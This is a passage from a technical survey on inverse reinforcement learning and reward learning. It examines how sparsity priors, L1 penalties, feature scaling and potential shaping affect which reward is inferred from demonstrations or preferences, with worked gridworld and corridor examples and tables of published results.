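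But the same fact that makes imitation easy leaves the weights undetermined, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

### What the penalty does to feature counts

Maximum-entropy IRL assumes that the demonstrator takes a path ξ with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sets out the standard version, in which φ(ξ) is the total of each feature along the path:

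P(ξ | w) = exp(w · φ(ξ)) / Z(w)

The normaliser Z(w) sums the numerator over all possible paths. The method picks the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The gradient of the average log-likelihood with respect to wᵢ is the gap gᵢ, the average count of feature i in the demonstrations minus its expected count under the model. Without a penalty, the method adjusts the weights until every gap is zero.

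Now subtract λ Σ|wᵢ| from the average log-likelihood. Raising a positive weight by a small amount h gains gᵢh and costs λh, so at the best weights the two must balance. A weight at zero is different, because moving it in either direction costs λh, and the move pays only if the gap is larger than λ. At the solution, therefore:

- gᵢ = λ wherever wᵢ is positive
- gᵢ = −λ wherever wᵢ is negative
- gᵢ lies between −λ and λ wherever wᵢ is zero

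With the penalty, the feature counts have to match only to within λ, and a feature gets weight only if its mismatch reaches λ. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) derives the unpenalised weights as Lagrange multipliers for the constraints requiring each feature count to match exactly. In these terms, the penalty relaxes each constraint to allow a mismatch of up to λ in either direction, and the multiplier is zero when the mismatch is smaller than λ.

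A commuter has two routes to work and takes the one through a park on 70% of days. With a weight of zero on the park, the model predicts 50%, which is 0.2 below the observed rate. Without a penalty, the weight is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If λ is 0.1, the prediction only has to reach 60%, and the weight falls to about 0.41. If λ is 0.2 or more, the park drops out of the inferred reward. Whether the inferred reward includes the commuter's mild but real liking for the park therefore depends on the observer's choice of λ.

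The gap is relative to what the model already predicts, so a feature can get zero weight even if the demonstrator cares about it a great deal. This can happen because another feature accounts for the behaviour or because the demonstrations never test it.

### Correlated features

Suppose a demonstrator walks home at night through a district where every lit street is busy and every dark street is quiet. The features "lit" and "busy" then have the same count on every route, so the probability of the walks depends only on the sum of the two weights. The weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) fit the walks equally well and have the same L1 norm. A prior that penalises the number of nonzero weights ranks (1, 1) below the other two, even if the demonstrator cares about both features, and ranks those two equally. If a solver returns one of those two, the choice is arbitrary and may depend on the order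 of the feature columns.

When two features are nearly the same, the data distinguish between them but can favour the wrong one. Suppose that, of ten routes, four are lit and busy, four are dark and quiet, one is lit but quiet, and one is busy but dark. The demonstrator cares only about light. We observe ten walks, nine on lit, busy routes and one taken by mistake on the dark, busy route. The average count is 0.9 for "lit" and 1.0 for "busy", against an expected 0.5 for each when both weights are zero. For any λ between 0.25 and 0.5, the penalised estimate puts all the weight on "busy".

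We can check this by setting the weight on "busy" so that the model's expected count for it is 1 − λ. Four of the five busy routes are lit, and one of the five quiet ones is, so the expected count for "lit" is 0.8(1 − λ) + 0.2λ. The gap for "lit" is 0.1 + 0.6λ, which is at most λ once λ reaches 0.25. If the odd walk had been on the lit, quiet route, the same calculation with the two features swapped would have kept "lit" and dropped "busy", so the motive the observer reports depends on one walk in ten.

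In the old district the mistake does little harm, since the two features nearly always occur together. In a district with a lit, quiet street and a dark, busy one, an agent with the inferred reward takes the dark street. Many more walks, with a smaller λ, would correct the error here, but not in the first district, where the two features always occur together.

### The choice of units

The L1 penalty adds up weights, and the size of a weight depends on the units of its feature. Imagine that the behaviour imposes a single requirement on two non-negative weights:

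2w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1

Using feature 1 alone takes a weight of 1/2, and using feature 2 alone takes a weight of 1, so the penalty selects feature 1. If feature 2 is a distance in yards and is converted to feet, its values triple, and the requirement changes from 2w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 to 2w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 1. Feature 2 alone then needs a weight of only 1/3, so the penalty selects feature 2, even though the demonstrator, the behaviour and the possible motives have not changed.

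Using an equal penalty on every weight as a prior means assuming that one unit of each feature is likely to matter about as much as one unit of any other. That may be reasonable if someone chose the units with this in mind. The usual remedy is to rescale every feature to a common variance or a common range, such as the interval from 0 to 1 that Abbeel and Ng use, so that yards and feet give the same answer. But the range has to come from some set of states. A feature that hardly varies on the demonstration map gets stretched until its smallest differences look important, and another map would stretch it differently. Counting non-zero weights avoids the problem of units, though in this example it would score the two features equally.

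Other measures of complexity have the same weakness and can even lean the opposite way. Qu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization*, choose among candidate sets of features by adding a complexity charge to a measure of misfit. Their misfit term asks whether small changes to the expert's policy would still improve its return, which should not happen if the reward is right. For weights that are non-negative and sum to 1, the charge is built on

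(1/√M) × Σ Φₚ

where M is the number of demonstrations and Φₚ is a bound on the size of feature p in the data. Converting feature 2 from yards to feet triples its contribution to this charge, whereas it makes the feature cheaper under an L1 penalty. The charge shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, so a richer set of features becomes affordable with more data.

### Methods that select or build features

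All of this assumes that someone has written a list of features. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the designer's work with an algorithm called FIRL. It starts from a large collection of simple component features and joins the ones relevant to the demonstrated policy into logical conjunctions, such as "close to a police car and driving fast". They showed the resulting driving policies on a stretch of simulated highway not used for training. Levine and colleagues (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, introduced GPIRL, which replaces the conjunctions with a smooth non-linear function and learns how relevant each feature is. GPIRL can represent more rewards but doesn't produce a list that a person can read.

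*Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) keeps the conjunctions and puts an explicit simplicity prior on them. One parameter of the prior controls how many conjunctions the reward uses, and another controls how many of the original features appear in any of them. The method then samples rewards from the posterior given the demonstrations.

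Choi and Kim first tested their method on a 32-by-32 grid with coloured objects. The true reward was 1 within three squares of colour 1 and two of colour 2, −2 within three squares of colour 1 but not two of colour 2, and 0 elsewhere. The candidate features had the form "the nearest object of colour i is less than j squares away". Their method returned four conjunctions, compared with 21 for FIRL. It also lost less value than FIRL, on the original grids and on new ones with the objects moved. It matched GPIRL when the demonstrator was optimal and did better than GPIRL when the demonstrator made random moves.

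Two of the four conjunctions are exactly the conditions in the true reward, with weights of 8.61 and −11.53. The third, with a weight of −7.29, repeats the second condition and adds "and colour 3 is less than nine squares away". The fourth, with a weight of 0.51, is "colour 3 is at least nine squares away". The true reward consists of two short conjunctions and does not involve colour 3. So the reward learned with a prior that favours few features includes the right ones, but also an irrelevant colour that increases the punishment by more than half in some places.

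Choi and Kim then tested the methods on 500 real trips by ten San Francisco taxis, over a network of 20,531 road segments. The features described road type, speed limit, number of lanes, whether a street was one-way, and turn angle. Choi and Kim measured how many turns each method predicted correctly and the share of the distance for which it predicted the right roads.

| Method | Turns predicted (%) | Route predicted (%) |
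|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.06 | 32.91 |
| Weights set from feature frequencies | 83.79 | 43.42 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, all features | 80.27 | 42.80 |
| Bayesian IRL, all features | 84.97 | 46.87 |
| Choi and Kim's method | 86.28 | 48.70 |

The gain in accuracy over ordinary Bayesian IRL is 1.3 percentage points on turns and 1.8 on routes. It isn't clear that sparsity caused the gain, because the new method could also use conjunctions and the older ones could not. The method also produces a reward of nine terms that anyone can check. Hard left turns have the largest penalty, −2.40, and roads with a limit above 40 mph have −1.38, compared with −0.12 for roads with a limit of 20 to 30 mph.

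At face value, this reward implies that the drivers dislike fast roads. Choi and Kim attribute this to the short trips, which averaged 2.27 miles. A driver who wants to arrive soon has little use for a highway on such a trip but would probably take one to the airport, where this reward would predict badly. The features did not include a road segment's length or travel time, so road type had to stand in for both. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* observes that features "inevitably miss factors the expert cared about", and a preference for few features cannot add a missing one.

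*Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) deals with continuous control, where nobody supplies a list of yes-or-no properties. The candidate features are the state variables, their squares and their pairwise products, so four state variables give 14 candidates. Matching the expected values of all the candidates means matching the mean and covariance of the states the expert visits.

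To choose among the candidate features, they estimate the density of the expert's data at each state and multiply these densities along each demonstrated path to get a rough probability for the path. Under the maximum-entropy model, the log-probability of a path should be a weighted sum of its features, up to a constant. They therefore score each candidate with an F-statistic, which measures how well that feature alone predicts the estimated log-probability. They keep the features with high scores and fit their weights by maximum-entropy IRL. They compared five ways of choosing features on three standard tasks, scoring each resulting policy by the true reward. The last row shows the score of a policy trained directly on that reward.

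| Features | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −467.78 | 8.4 | −500 |
| Random selection | −846.87 | 8.41 | −499.83 |
| Picked by hand | −214.13 | 92.86 | −500 |
| All candidates | −220.81 | 114.71 | −132.32 |
| Selected automatically | −216.84 | 454.9 | −134.64 |
| Trained on the true reward | −156.99 | 500 | −73.50 |

Selecting features made a large difference on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. On the other two tasks it did about as well as using every candidate feature, though the agent visited states more like the expert's. Baimukashev and colleagues suggest that the extra features bring in noise and spurious correlations. The result supports small feature sets as a way to learn a good policy, but it is little evidence about the expert's motive, since the true rewards on CartPole and Acrobot don't involve squares or products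 of state variables. CartPole gives 1 for every step with the pole upright, and Acrobot gives −1 for every step before reaching the target.

Scoring each feature alone also treats correlated features in the opposite way from the L1 penalty. Two copies of the same feature get the same score, so the method would keep both or neither. It can also overlook a feature that matters only in combination with another. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) likewise selects the reward's component features automatically before running IRL.

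### Sparse weights learned from comparisons

An observer can also learn a reward from people's choices between pairs of alternatives. This is how developers train the reward models used to fine-tune language models. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, assume that people choose the alternative with the higher reward more often, and that only k of the d weights in that reward are non-zero. In their example, a person choosing a smartphone may consider only the price, the camera and the interface.

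Sparsity provably reduces the data required to learn a reward. With n comparisons and d features, the best achievable error in predicting reward differences is of order d/n in general, and k log(d/k)/n if only k features have nonzero weights. If 92 of 2,048 features matter, the sparse case needs about a seventh as many comparisons for the same error, ignoring constants. An estimator that searches for the best set of k features reaches the sparse rate, but the search is impractical. The L1 penalty comes close, with an error of order k log(d)/n, under a condition on the features.

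That condition rules out strong correlation between features. Like the null space property, it requires any error concentrated on a few weights to show up in the predictions. Two identical features violate it, since adding 1 to one weight and subtracting 1 from the other changes no prediction. If two features are scaled so that each has a mean square difference of 1 between the alternatives, a correlation above 0.5 also violates it. Without the condition, Yao and colleagues can still bound the error of the predictions, at a slower rate of √(k log(d)/n), but not the error of the weights. A model can therefore predict well on comparisons like those it was trained on while using the wrong features.

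In their experiments with language models, the L1 penalty raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by at least 3% when they froze the body of Llama-3.2-1B and trained only a final layer of 2,048 weights. When they trained the entire network, the gain was 0.9%, both for this model and for the much smaller Pythia-70M.

These results don't show that people judge answers by a few dozen criteria, because the number of features used depends on the sample size and on how the network represents answers. On one of the two datasets, the frozen model used about 4.5% of the features with 800 comparisons and 7.5% with 3,200, or roughly 92 and 154 features. On the other, the share rose from 4.2% to 7.2%. The penalty weight was half as large in the bigger samples, as the theory recommends, and the count was still rising. The features are also the internal coordinates of a network, and rotating them would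 leave every reward unchanged but turn a sparse set of weights into a dense one. When the entire network is trainable, the scale of the features can change too. The network can in principle double all its features and halve all its final weights, which halves the penalty and changes nothing else.

Sparsity may also disappear when a method learns a policy without an explicit reward model. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) gives an example where answers have two parts and the reward for the first part has sparse weights. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, has to learn a score for the first part that includes the expected value of the second. This adds dense weights to the score, so the error returns to order d/n.

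### Rewards that change over time

Shehab and colleagues study rewards that can change at every time step, as when a person explores for a while, gets thirsty, looks for water and then goes home. They take all the rewards that explain a noisy demonstrator's policy and look for the simplest, which under one prior is the reward that changes the fewest times and under the other is the reward built from the fewest features. The second prior does not assume that the features are known.

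Finding the rewards that change the fewest times is a sparsity problem for the differences between successive rewards. Such problems are usually hard to solve exactly, but this one has a fast exact algorithm. The algorithm starts at the last time step and works backwards, looking for the longest stretch that a single reward can explain. It finds the start of that stretch by bisection, checking at each trial point whether a system of linear equations has a solution. It then repeats the search from there until it reaches the first time step.

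Being greedy does no harm here for two reasons. Any part of an explainable stretch is itself explainable, so a longer stretch at the end never makes the remainder harder to divide. The second reason is less obvious. The value that the agent attaches to each state at the end of a stretch depends on the rewards chosen for later steps, and an unlucky choice might have made the earlier stretch impossible to explain. It cannot, because potential shaping can absorb the difference. If the value of each state at the boundary changes by δ(s), adding δ(s) − γ · (expected δ at the next state) to the reward at every step of the stretch compensates exactly and keeps the reward constant over time. (The published proof adjusts only the last step, which would itself introduce a change of reward, but the result holds with this correction.)

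Shehab and colleagues tested the algorithm on a five-by-five grid over 50 time steps. Each true reward started from random values and changed at five random times, each time by a random perturbation. Given the exact policy, the algorithm found all five changes. Given a finite number of trajectories, it can only estimate the action probabilities, so it accepts any reward that fits within an error margin. The table shows averages over ten rewards. The score measures how well the inferred stretches agree with the true ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

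| Trajectories | Agreement with true stretches | Changes found |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.393 | 1.1 |
| 400,000 | 0.566 | 2.0 |
| 800,000 | 0.674 | 3.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.726 | 3.5 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.881 | 4.1 |
| 4,000,000 | 0.968 | 4.8 |
| 8,000,000 | 1.000 | 5.0 |

Eight million trajectories is a lot for 25 squares, but far fewer would leave a wide error margin. The algorithm needs estimates of how often the agent takes each action in each square at each time step, and Shehab and colleagues set the confidence level at 0.9999. If the agent visits the squares evenly and takes each of the five actions equally often, 200,000 trajectories give a margin of about 14% on each action's probability, which is enough to hide a modest change in the reward. Eight million give a margin of about 2%.

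As long as the true reward lies within the margin, the minimum number of changes cannot exceed the true number, so the algorithm can undercount changes but not overcount them. Shehab and colleagues present this as an advantage because the method explains scarce data with a simpler model. But an observer with 200,000 trajectories would report one change when there were five.

For the second prior, the reward at each time step is written as a column of numbers, and the columns are placed side by side in a matrix. If every column is a weighted sum of the same two features, the matrix has rank 2. Finding the fewest features therefore means minimising the rank, which is intractable in general. Shehab and colleagues instead minimise the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which is a substitute for rank just as the L1 norm is a substitute for the number of non-zero entries.

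Minimising the nuclear norm as a substitute for the number of features can miss the simplest answer here too. Suppose there are two states, with rewards of 1 and 2 at the first time step, and 2 and an unknown y at the second. If y = 4, the rewards at the second step are twice those at the first, so one feature suffices, and the nuclear norm is 5. But the nuclear norm is smallest at y = 1, where it is 4 and the rewards need two features. In their experiments, Shehab and colleagues found the approximation accurate enough, and a refined version gave identical results.

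The test used a grid with a home square and a water square. The true reward was a weighted sum of two features, one for being at home and one for being at the water, and the weights drifted randomly over time. The method recovered both features more cleanly than an earlier method for changing rewards by Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, but the earlier method was given far fewer demonstrations because it scales badly. Low rank determines only the space that the features span, so "home plus water" and "home minus water" would fit as well as "home" and "water". To make the comparison, Shehab and colleagues aligned their recovered features with the true ones, which an observer who does not know the true reward cannot do.

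The transfer test does not depend on that alignment. A reward learned on the open grid was used to compute the best policy on two altered grids, one with barriers and one with sticky squares where every action left the agent in place with probability 0.8. The numbers are log-likelihoods of behaviour produced by the true reward on the new grid, so higher (less negative) is better.

| Policy | Barriers | Sticky squares |
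|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the true reward | −1.2495 | −1.2223 |
| Fewest features | −1.2516 | −1.2438 |
| Ashwood, Jha and Pillow's method | −1.3546 | −1.2778 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, constant reward | −1.3236 | −1.3279 |
| Old policy, unchanged | −1.2851 | −1.3021 |

On the grid with barriers, the reward with the fewest features closed 94% of the gap between keeping the old policy and knowing the true reward, and both rival methods did worse than keeping the old policy. On the grid with sticky squares, it closed 73% of the gap. These results are evidence on the second standard of success, the same behaviour under new dynamics, which most of the other tests in this section do not address. A reward that fits the old grid contains a term for the expected value of the next state, computed with the old transition probabilities. If that term is wrong, it no longer cancels on the new grid, so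 the prior's choice among rewards that fit the old grid equally well affects behaviour on the new one.

In both experiments, though, Shehab and colleagues built the true rewards to have the structure that their method looks for. The comparison also favoured their method in one respect, because the maximum-entropy baseline had to explain a changing reward with a constant one (although it was given the true features). Each true reward is simple under only one of the two priors. The rewards with only five changes consist of six sets of random values over 125 combinations of square and action, so describing them takes six features. The reward with only two features has weights that drift at every step, so it changes 49 times in 50 steps.

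## The sparsest reward among shaped versions of the same reward

Potential shaping can make a simple reward look complicated. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the corner of a grid. Adding shaping terms built from a random potential gives nearly every move its own reward but doesn't change the ranking of policies. Someone who has only the shaped reward and doesn't know the potential can try to remove the shaping by searching the shaping class for its sparsest member. In this section, a reward is sparse if it is zero on most possible transitions.

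The methods in the previous sections used sparsity to decide what a demonstrator wants. This search starts from a reward that someone has already learned or written, and it never leaves that reward's shaping class, so it cannot turn a wrong reward into a right one. The problem is to

minimise over Φ: Σ f( r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) )

where the sum runs over the possible transitions. If f(x) = |x|, the sum is the L1 norm. If f is 1 for any non-zero reward and 0 otherwise, it is the count. When episodes can end, Φ must be zero in terminal states.

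A state's potential affects only the rewards on transitions into and out of that state. Raising Φ(s) by 1 subtracts 1 from the reward on every exit and adds γ to the reward on every entrance. (The reward on a transition that stays in s changes by γ − 1.) Shaping can therefore remove a reward from one exit, but this changes the rewards on all the other exits and on every entrance. When states have many entrances and exits, moving a sparse reward tends to make it less sparse. If a state has only one entrance and one exit, shaping can move a reward from one to the other without increasing the number of nonzero rewards.

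### A cost per step or a payment at the goal

Suppose every step costs an agent 1, including the step into the goal, where the episode ends. The discount factor is 0.9. Set the potential to −10 everywhere except at the goal, where it is 0. The shaped rewards are:

- Between ordinary squares: −1 + 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 0
- Into the goal: −1 + 0.9 × 0 + 10 = 9

The penalty on every step has become a single reward of 9 for entering the goal. For example, a route of three steps has a return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71 under the first reward function and 0.81 × 9 = 7.29 under the second. The difference is 10, as it is for every route from an ordinary square.

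On a ten-by-ten grid with the goal in a corner, there are 358 possible moves between neighbouring squares, and two of them enter the goal. Shaping cuts the number of non-zero rewards from 358 to 2 and the L1 norm from 358 to 18. If the designer wanted the agent to reach the goal, preferably soon, the sparse version makes that easy to see. On a very small map, the L1 norm can favour the step cost instead, because with one way into the goal and fewer than nine possible transitions, the step costs add up to less than 9, the L1 norm of the sparse version.

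The conversion fails without discounting. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, point out that when γ = 1, adding a constant to the potential changes nothing, so a potential of −10 on all ordinary squares leaves the penalty for moving between them at 1. No other potential removes the penalty from every move, because the shaping terms for stepping to a neighbouring square and back cancel, leaving a total penalty of 2 for the round trip. The best potential on the grid is minus each square's distance from the goal. Moves towards the goal then have no penalty and moves away have a penalty of 2, which leaves 178 non-zero rewards and an L1 norm of 356.

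The two rewards differ in this case, because an undiscounted agent has a reason to hurry if it loses reward at each step, but not if its only reward is 9 at the goal.

### Searching the class by gradient descent

Jenner and Gleave developed this kind of search as a way to check learned rewards before anyone uses them. They treat the learned reward as a black box that returns a number for each transition. They add a shaping term with an adjustable potential and use gradient descent to find the potential that minimizes a chosen objective, computed on the shaped reward. In gridworlds the potential is a table with one number per state. In a continuous task it is a small neural network or, where that is enough, a linear function.

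Gradient descent cannot minimise the number of non-zero rewards directly, because that number jumps when a reward reaches zero. A learned reward also usually contains some noise, so no potential would make many of its entries exactly zero. Jenner and Gleave therefore used two substitutes, |r| and log(1 + |r|), averaged over transitions. The logarithm is closer to a count because each additional unit of reward on the same transition adds less to it. Two rewards of 1 and a single reward of 2 have the same L1 norm, but their logarithmic terms sum to 1.39 and 1.10.

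They kept the scale of the reward fixed, since the search could otherwise lower either cost simply by shrinking the whole reward towards zero.

To cover simple rewards that are not sparse, they also tried a smoothness penalty, which grows with the differences between the rewards of successive transitions. They suggest showing a person the version that minimizes each penalty and letting that person pick the most readable one.

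The first test used rewards on a ten-by-ten grid. The Goal reward is 1 in the top right corner square and 0 elsewhere. The Path reward encourages the agent to follow a diagonal path to the goal. Jenner and Gleave shaped each reward with three potentials: the Manhattan distance to the goal (the number of horizontal and vertical moves), the negative of that distance, and random values.

The search left the undisguised Goal reward largely unchanged and turned the disguised versions into something close to it. It also recovered a recognisable diagonal from the disguised Path rewards. Path is not sparse, so its L1 norm is fairly high, but the shaped versions have even higher norms. The L1 and logarithmic sparsity measures gave similar results, though the logarithmic one gave a slightly less symmetric picture on Path.

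In mountain car, a standard control task, a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. The task has infinitely many transitions, so Jenner and Gleave plotted the reward over time along expert trajectories. For two linear potentials, the logarithmic costs recovered the original reward up to a constant. For a more complicated potential, the same costs simplified the reward without fully recovering the original.

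These tests show that the search can undo shaping when a simple reward exists. The experimenters started with a simple reward in each case, so the tests don't measure how often a real learned reward has a simple version.

### Rewards that stay noisy

Jenner and Gleave then applied the search to rewards learned from synthetic data by two methods. Adversarial IRL trains a reward to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's, while training the learner to make the two indistinguishable. Preference learning fits a reward to choices between pieces of behaviour.

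On the grids, the rewards learned from preferences still looked very noisy after the search, although the goal was somewhat easier to see. The rewards from adversarial IRL were even further from the true ones, and no potential made them match. On mountain car, sparsity made the rewards learned from preferences considerably simpler, though some noise remained. The improvement was especially large when the simulated person had judged behaviour by a shaped reward, a case Jenner and Gleave included because people tend to reward progress as well as success.

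If a learned reward had been a shaped version of the true Goal reward, the true reward would have been among the candidates, and the search should have found something at least as sparse. The scale would not have mattered, because a reward of 3 at the goal is as sparse as a reward of 1. The search is also unlikely to have failed on the grids, because the L1 objective is convex with a table of potentials, so gradient descent has no false minima to get stuck in. Jenner and Gleave conclude that the algorithms had learned something other than a shaped version of the true reward.

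That conclusion seems right, but its practical implications are weaker than they sound. A reward from another class may still produce the right behaviour on the training grid, and demonstrations on one grid could not have identified the class anyway. The noisy pictures are a reason to doubt that the learned rewards would transfer to other dynamics, but they don't show how much performance would suffer, since small errors on many transitions can look bad without doing much harm. Jenner and Gleave go further and suggest that reward learning often produces models significantly different from what the user wants, which is a lot to infer from two grid tasks and one control task with simulated feedback.

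A clean picture can also show the wrong reward. A reward for reaching the wrong corner is exactly as sparse as one for reaching the right corner, so a person still has to look at the picture and recognise the mistake.

A larger equivalence class might remove more of the noise. Jenner and Gleave mention allowing redistribution among next states, but this would hide errors that someone needs to see when checking whether a reward transfers to other dynamics.

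Later work usually picks a standard member of each class to compare rewards, and less often to make them readable. Jenner and colleagues choose the member with the smallest L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared rewards), which is unique in every shaping class. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a similar result for the wider class that includes redistribution among next states. Unlike minimizing the L1 norm, minimizing the L2 norm guarantees a unique reward, but that reward is rarely sparse.

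### A corridor with a charger at the end

A robot in a hall can wait or go through a door into a one-way corridor. The corridor has three states, each with only one exit. Leaving the third state takes the robot to a charger, gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The discount factor is again 0.9.

If the potentials of the three corridor states are set to 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and those of the hall and the charger stay at 0, the reward for the last step becomes 1 − 1 = 0. The rewards for the moves inside the corridor are 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 and 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0. The reward for going through the door is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. Shaping has moved the whole reward from the charger to the door and multiplied it by 0.9 for each of the three steps.

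Both versions have one non-zero reward on the possible transitions, so they tie on the count. The L1 norm is smaller for the version that rewards the door, at 0.729 rather than 1. In general, an earlier reward can be smaller and still have the same effect on a discounted return, so along a forced route the L1 norm is smaller when the reward is on the step that commits the agent than when it is on the outcome that follows.

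Another version has an even lower sparsity penalty than the one that rewards the door. If we also raise the hall's potential to 0.729, the door gives no reward and waiting gives a reward of 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.729 = −0.0729. The table compares the three versions with the one that has the smallest L2 norm.

| Version | Waiting | Door | Moves inside corridor | Step to charger | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
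| Payment at the charger | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Payment at the door | 0 | 0.729 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.729 |
| Fine for waiting | −0.0729 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.0729 |
| Smallest L2 norm | −0.0708 | 0.0071 | 0.0064 and 0.0057 | 0.0052 | 0.0951 |

Someone reading the first row would say that the robot wants to charge. The second row suggests that it likes going through the door, and the third that it dislikes the hall. All four rewards rank policies identically, and the first three have the same number of nonzero values. Only the first shows what the designer cares about, and it has the largest L1 norm of the four.

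The layout of the map determines which version is sparsest, even when the robot's purpose stays the same. If the hall opens onto other rooms, a uniform penalty has to apply to moves in those rooms too. With more than ten possible moves outside the corridor, the penalties add up to more than 0.729, so the reward at the door has the smaller total. If two doors lead into the corridor, moving the reward to the doors would create two rewards of 0.729, so a single reward of 0.81 one step later has the smaller total.

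This also explains why the search did well on Jenner and Gleave's Goal grid. Most squares there have several entrances and exits, so shaping cannot move a reward from one transition to another without also adding nonzero rewards to other transitions.

### Transitions that were impossible

The search counts only transitions that the agent can make, which can be a small share of the pairs of states that a reward function covers. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, calculate that a ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, since any square might lead to any other. An agent that moves only to neighbouring squares can make fewer than 400 of them.

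Suppose the original reward pays 1 for the step from the third corridor state to the charger and 0 for everything else, including transitions that the building does not allow. After we move the payment to the door, several of those impossible transitions have rewards:

| Transition | Original reward | Payment moved to the door |
|---|---|---|
| First corridor state back to hall | 0 | −0.81 |
| Second corridor state back to hall | 0 | −0.9 |
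| Third corridor state back to hall | 0 | −1 |
| Hall straight to second corridor state | 0 | 0.81 |
| Hall straight to third corridor state | 0 | 0.9 |

The sparse picture of the reward leaves all this out, which does no harm until someone alters the building. If a builder makes it possible to walk back from the first corridor state to the hall, the shaped reward for doing so is −0.81, and a round trip through the door and back is worth 0.729 − 0.9 × 0.81 = 0. But a programmer who had copied the reward from the picture would write "0.729 for going through the door, 0 otherwise". The robot could then walk in and out forever without charging, collecting 0.729 every second step for a return of about 3.84.

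A shortcut causes a different mistake. If the builder opens a hatch from the hall to the third corridor state, the original reward makes the hatch worth 0.9 and the door worth 0.729. The copied reward makes the hatch worth nothing, so the robot takes the longer route through the door.

To avoid these errors, the programmer has to keep the potential and use it to calculate rewards for new transitions. Jenner and colleagues define rewards only on allowed transitions, so their comparisons between rewards don't depend on the values given to impossible transitions. This does not mean the missing rewards can be set arbitrarily if those transitions later become possible. Jenner and colleagues also prove that, even when some transitions are known to be impossible, potential shaping is the only additive change that preserves the optimal policies in every compatible environment. The proof assumes that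 wherever a state can lead to two different next states, separate actions could lead to each.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) reports a similar risk with rewards written by language models. These rewards don't have to take the form of potential shaping, so a bonus for each step can favour longer trajectories or a delayed ending, and even a one-time bonus can change which trajectory is best.

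### New endings and new discount factors

Even a version that is correct on every existing transition can lead a designer to choose the wrong reward for a new state. For example, the grid can give a reward of −1 for each step or, equivalently, 9 for entering the goal. If someone adds an emergency exit that also ends the episode, a designer working with the step rewards would probably give −1 for the step through the exit, as for any other step, while one working with the goal reward would probably give 0.

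With step penalties, the agent heads for whichever is nearer, the exit or the goal, because either one ends the penalties. With a reward only at the goal, it ignores the exit. The two versions agreed on the old map, where the goal was the only way to end the episode. Since a terminal state has a potential of zero, a penalty of 1 for the step through the exit is equivalent to a reward of 9 for it, the same as for the goal. The sparse version is safer to extend here if the designer cares about the goal, and the step penalty is safer if the designer only wants the agent to finish quickly.

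Rewards in the same class can also lead to different behaviour when the discount factor changes. For example, the robot in the hall could have another option, a side exit that pays 0.5 at once and ends the episode. At γ = 0.9, the corridor is worth 0.729 whether the payment is at the charger or at the door, so the robot goes through the door in both versions. At γ = 0.5, a payment at the charger is worth only 0.125 from the hall, so the robot takes the side exit. A payment at the door is still worth 0.729, so in that version the robot still enters the corridor.

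The correct behaviour depends on why the discount factor changed. If the robot should now care less about later outcomes, it should give up on the charger, and the version that places the reward at the charger makes it do so. A user who has only the version with the reward at the door can't recover the original effect without knowing the old discount factor and the length of the corridor.

Removing the discount matters most where the agent can get stuck. Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, study robots that may fall down a staircase or get trapped on a steep slope. They find that if some plan is certain to reach the goal, then any plan that minimises expected step penalties without discounting is also certain to reach it, but that neither step penalties nor a reward at the goal guarantees this once discounting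 is added.

Suppose a robot can take a one-step route with a 50% chance of a fall from which it cannot recover, or a safe route of ten steps. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 9 at the goal, the risky route is worth 4.5 and the safe one 9 × 0.9⁹, or about 3.5. A penalty of 1 per step, with the same discounting, also makes the risky route better. Without discounting, the step penalty makes the robot choose the safe route, because after a fall it would lose 1 per step for ever. An undiscounted goal reward also makes the safe route better, but it gives a safe route of ten steps the same value as one of a thousand.

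### Learning speed

The choice of reward within a class does not affect an optimal planner, but it may greatly affect a learner. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) compared a goal reward with a step cost on a chain of 60 states, where the agent starts at one end and the goal is at the other. The agent used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state and updates those estimates from experience. The agent learned faster with the step cost than with the sparser goal reward.

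The result agrees with a 1993 theoretical analysis by Koenig and Simmons, which Sowerby and colleagues summarise. If a learner's estimates all start at zero, the time it takes to learn good behaviour from a goal reward can grow exponentially with the number of states. With step costs, that time grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

The starting estimates explain the difference. Until the agent first reaches the goal, a goal reward gives it nothing to learn from, so it wanders at random. With step costs, each action it tries starts to look worse than the untried ones, so it explores new places. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates Wiewiora's general result that, when the learner keeps a table of values, shaping with a potential Φ is equivalent to starting the value estimates at Φ.

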